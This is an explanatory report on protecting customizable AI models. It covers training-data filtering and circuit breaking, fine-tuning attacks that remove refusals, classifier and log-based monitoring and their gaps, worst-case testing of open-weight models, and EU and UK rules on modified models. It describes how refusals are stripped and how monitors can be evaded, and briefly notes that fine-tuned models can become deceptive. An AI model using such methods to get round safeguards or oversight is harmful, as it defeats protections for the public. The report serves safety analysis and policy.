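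The filter had two stages. First, a language model compiled a list of key terms from about 24,000 documents on the subject. Training documents with fewer than two of these terms were kept, which settled more than 90 percent of cases with little computation. A small classifier then selected which of the remaining documents to remove, using less than 1 percent of the computing power needed for training. The stricter version of the filter used only the word list and removed 8 to 9 percent of documents. The other version added the classifier in the last phase of training, where it kept nearly half of the documents that the list had flagged.

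Multiple-choice tests can overstate what a model knows. On the standard test, always picking the longest answer scores 46 percent, while guessing among the four options would score 25. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a harder version, in which the model rated each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version, and the researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

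Researchers compared filtering with circuit breaking, one of the strongest methods that developers can apply after pretraining. Circuit breaking trains adapters that scramble a model's activations when the text concerns a forbidden subject.

| Test | Filtered training data | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on harmless text | Held | Failed quickly |
| Fine-tuning on text about the forbidden subject | Held much longer | Failed much sooner |
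| Answer supplied in the prompt | Failed | Held |
| Fine-tuning, with the answer also supplied | Failed | Failed |

Filtering is most clearly useful against accidental loss of protection, because harmless fine-tuning can't revive facts that a model never learned. It also withstood deliberate retraining for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times what earlier methods withstood. O'Brien and colleagues concede that this is not much in absolute terms, since anyone who can run a hundred steps can cheaply run thousands. They expect good data to be the larger obstacle. The research collection they used for the attack cost more than $200,000 to produce, including its test questions. Someone who already has a large library of truly dangerous material may also have less need for the model.

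The main weakness of filtering is that a model can still use information supplied from outside. The researchers had an AI model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, write 1,000 questions based on scientific abstracts, then gave the tested models each question with the abstract that contained the answer, as a search tool might. The filtered models did well. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with the same search tool could read the abstract without the model's help. That is less reassuring for AI agents, which may find and combine many sources faster than a novice could. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model prevented it from using the supplied answers, but fine-tuning undid this protection.

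Filtering also seems to work for knowledge but not for attitudes. Two other groups removed toxic and other harmful text from the training data and found that their models were sometimes easier to attack than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that helping with a weapon takes precise facts found in a small part of the training data, whereas a model can pick up rudeness or a willingness to comply almost anywhere. If they are right, filtering would do little about a fine-tuned model that becomes deceptive or insulting.

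The researchers tested only small models with no chat training, and only on multiple-choice questions. A much larger model might work out some of the missing facts from related science. The researchers also tested their own defense, and several defenses described earlier did worse when outsiders tested them. Still, there is more reason to expect this one to last, because an attacker has to teach the model something new instead of reviving what it already knows.

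### Classifiers outside the model

Customization doesn't affect the separate classifiers that a host can run alongside a model. An input classifier checks each request before the model answers, and an output classifier checks the answer and can stop it partway.

Suppose each classifier misses 10 percent of harmful exchanges and wrongly blocks 1 percent of harmless ones. If their mistakes were unrelated, only 1 percent of harmful exchanges would get past both, and together they would block about 2 percent of harmless ones. In practice, a request disguised well enough to get past the first classifier may lead to an answer that also looks harmless, so more than 1 percent would probably get through. O'Brien and colleagues also expect input classifiers to stop many but not all attacks, and suggest filtering the training data of closed models as well.

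The host also has to decide which subjects a classifier should cover. One that screens only for help with biological weapons would rarely interfere with ordinary use, but it would miss dangerous dieting advice from a school's study aid. Covering every kind of harm might catch that advice, but it would also block more of a hospital's legitimate questions about overdoses. Classifiers therefore work best as a replacement for lost refusals when they cover a few extreme dangers. For milder harms, the host still needs the customized model itself to respond safely.

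### Customer checks and retained records

A provider can reserve some abilities for customers it has vetted. According to AWS (2026), Claude Mythos 5.1 is the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.1, which anyone can buy, but Mythos retains its full abilities in cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic offers limited access to it for research in those fields. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could instead leave dangerous knowledge out of the model and let trusted users connect it to a database that contains the missing facts. Filtered models easily use information they are given, which becomes an advantage in this arrangement.

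Vetting a customer once doesn't reveal what they do later, so providers also keep records. Since June 9, 2026, Anthropic has kept prompts and outputs from its most capable models for 30 days, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. It then deletes them unless they are part of a safety investigation or the law requires it to keep them. The records may therefore be gone if an investigator first hears of a problem two months later.

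Some businesses have privacy obligations that make such records difficult, so Anthropic is introducing a system that can keep them in the customer's cloud account, with a phased rollout planned from the fall of 2026. Alerts from the automated monitoring go to the customer and nobody at Anthropic reads them, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. The Stack reports that OpenAI introduced a similar policy in August.

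This arrangement is suited to detecting exploitation by third parties, because a customer such as a bank wants to know if an outsider is misusing its chatbot. It is much weaker when the customer misuses the model, because the warning then goes to the customer. Anthropic limits the system to eligible customers, so safety depends heavily on how well it chooses them.

### Testing a model as if its refusals were gone

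Nobody can enforce classifiers or record-keeping on a model that people run on their own computers. A developer who plans to publish a model's weights should therefore assume that some users will remove its refusals, and should find out what those users could then do with it.

*Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, published in August 2025, describes how OpenAI fine-tuned its open-weight model gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, then compared it with other open and closed models. The fine-tuned model did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below the "High" level for biological risk in its own safety framework.

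Unlike an attack success rate, which measures only how often a model complies, this kind of test measures how useful the model's help is. A model that answers every dangerous request with vague or wrong information may be less of a threat than one that rarely complies but gives expert help when it does.

The result is still only a minimum estimate, because other people may find better ways to train the model. OpenAI also had an interest in the outcome, since it wanted to publish the model. The test covers only one point in time, but the weights stay available for as long as anyone keeps a copy, so a model that seems safe to release could become more useful to criminals as the tools around it improve.

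More recent open-weight models come closer to the abilities that worry developers. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) describes tests of GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, that Anthropic published in September 2026. GLM-5.3 built a complete attack on a known browser flaw in 50 of 410 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous to release publicly, succeeded in 56, a difference that could easily be chance. Vonk estimates that removing GLM-5.3's refusals costs about $1,200. These figures need some caution because they come secondhand from a personal blog, but if they are right, the model's refusals offer little protection against a serious criminal.

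### How much safer is a closed model?

Stanford HAI argued in 2024 that a closed model with a fine-tuning API is "much closer" in risk to an open one than policymakers assumed. It advised them to pay less attention to that distinction and more to sharing information, reducing risks and overseeing how people use models. It based this argument on Qi and colleagues' finding that refusals were about as easy to remove through OpenAI's API as from downloaded weights.

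That finding covers only the removal of refusals, which is the first step toward harm. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attacker can remove a model's refusals 90 percent of the time, whether the model is open or closed. If the company hosting the closed model disables 70 percent of the altered copies before anyone misuses them, the attacker succeeds 27 percent of the time with the closed model and 90 percent with the open one. Stanford HAI doesn't estimate how many copies a provider would catch. Its conclusion is reasonable for a service that doesn't test its customers' models, or that lets them download their adapters, but it is too strong for one that tests each copy, monitors how people use it and can turn it off.

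Logging use and revoking access, which people who favor closed models stress, are real protections, but they often work only after someone has misused the model. Suspending a fraud ring's account can still prevent further messages, but suspending the account of someone who has already received instructions for a weapon doesn't take the instructions back. For the worst dangers, the provider has to block the answer or make sure the model can't write it.

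One argument for open customization is independence. Vonk points out that nobody can take away, reprice or quietly change a model that runs on a user's own machine, but acknowledges that this also makes a dangerous model impossible to recall. Researchers benefit from open models too. Nearly all the steering experiments described earlier needed access to a model's activations, and O'Brien and colleagues published their filtered models so that others could study them. These benefits are a strong argument for having good open models, but a weaker one for opening the most capable models, because a hospital or university laboratory can often do its work with a model that would be of little use to a weapons maker. Some safety research needs the largest models, but providers can give vetted researchers access to those without publishing the weights.

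Another argument is that a new model adds little risk if people can already download one that is nearly as capable. GLM-5.3 strengthens this argument because an attacker who can't customize Claude can use it instead. Hall, in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, similarly sees the popularity of Chinese open-weight models as limiting what developers' own safeguards can achieve.

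But small additions accumulate. If each of ten releases is only 5 percent more dangerous than the one before, the last is 63 percent more dangerous than the original model, even though each developer could truthfully call its own contribution minor. Delaying a release also helps. According to Vonk, Anthropic decided to withhold Mythos Preview about five months before its tests of GLM-5.3, and in that time software companies could fix flaws that such models can find. The argument is therefore strongest when a comparable model is already in wide use, and much weaker when a developer only expects a competitor to publish one soon.

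### EU duties for people who modify a model

The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose AI model to document the model and publish a summary of its training data, among other duties. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) cover who counts as a provider. Someone who modifies another company's model becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. Even then, they have to document only the changes and the new training data.

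The act classes the most advanced models as having "systemic risk". If the original model is one of these, the law presumes that the modified version has systemic risk too, according to the law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025). The modifier then has to notify the Commission and meet the additional safety obligations for such models.

Very little customization comes near this threshold. O'Brien and colleagues' attack used about 300 million tokens, roughly 0.06 percent of the 550 billion in the original training, and would have needed about 600 times as many to reach a third. A person who removes a model's refusals with ten examples therefore doesn't become a provider under this test. The high threshold works well for sparing businesses that make minor changes, as the Commission intended, but computing power is a poor guide to whether a change has made a model dangerous.

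The original provider's duties matter more here. The provider of a model with systemic risk has to test it against attacks, reduce the risks found and report serious incidents, even if it publishes the weights under an open-source license. The FAQ doesn't specify whether the provider must also test a version of the model with its refusals removed.

The guidelines are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively. The Commission set August 2, 2026 as the date it would start enforcing the duties, including through fines. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

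### British law on abusive image models

Britain has passed a law aimed at image models fine-tuned to produce sexual abuse images of children. Making or possessing such images, including AI-generated ones, was already illegal there, but possessing the models was not. According to the government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet, offenders have trained ordinary image models on abuse material or on pictures of a particular child, and have sold the results. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove such material, found one webpage with links to models depicting 128 named victims.

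The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offense to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer a "thing" for creating these images. The word covers programs, electronic information and services, so it should include a LoRA adapter as well as a complete model. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. A company's directors and managers can also be guilty if they consented to the offense.

Intended use matters under this law, whereas the EU test depends on the amount of computing. According to the factsheet, the offense is aimed at people who optimize models for abuse, not AI developers whose models others misuse. A company whose image model lost some of its concept erasure during harmless fine-tuning would therefore probably not be guilty. People charged with possessing or supplying such a model have a defense if they prove that they neither knew nor had reason to suspect what it was.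 Websites that store users' files are also protected if they didn't know what a file was and removed it promptly once they did. A separate measure lets the government authorize organizations to possess these models for testing, which developers and researchers need to check their safeguards lawfully.

In late August 2026, the official text of the act still marked the offense as prospective, meaning not yet in force, in every part of the United Kingdom. Ministers in London and Edinburgh and the Department of Justice in Northern Ireland choose the starting dates under the act's commencement section.

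Another section of the act, *Purported intimate image generators*, makes it an offense to make, adapt or supply tools for producing fake intimate images. The Home Office published police guidance on the offense, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators*, in October 2026. The offense could apply to some of the adapters that people have shared for making sexual pictures of real adults. A general model of a celebrity's face would be a harder case, because prosecutors would have to show that its maker meant it for intimate images.
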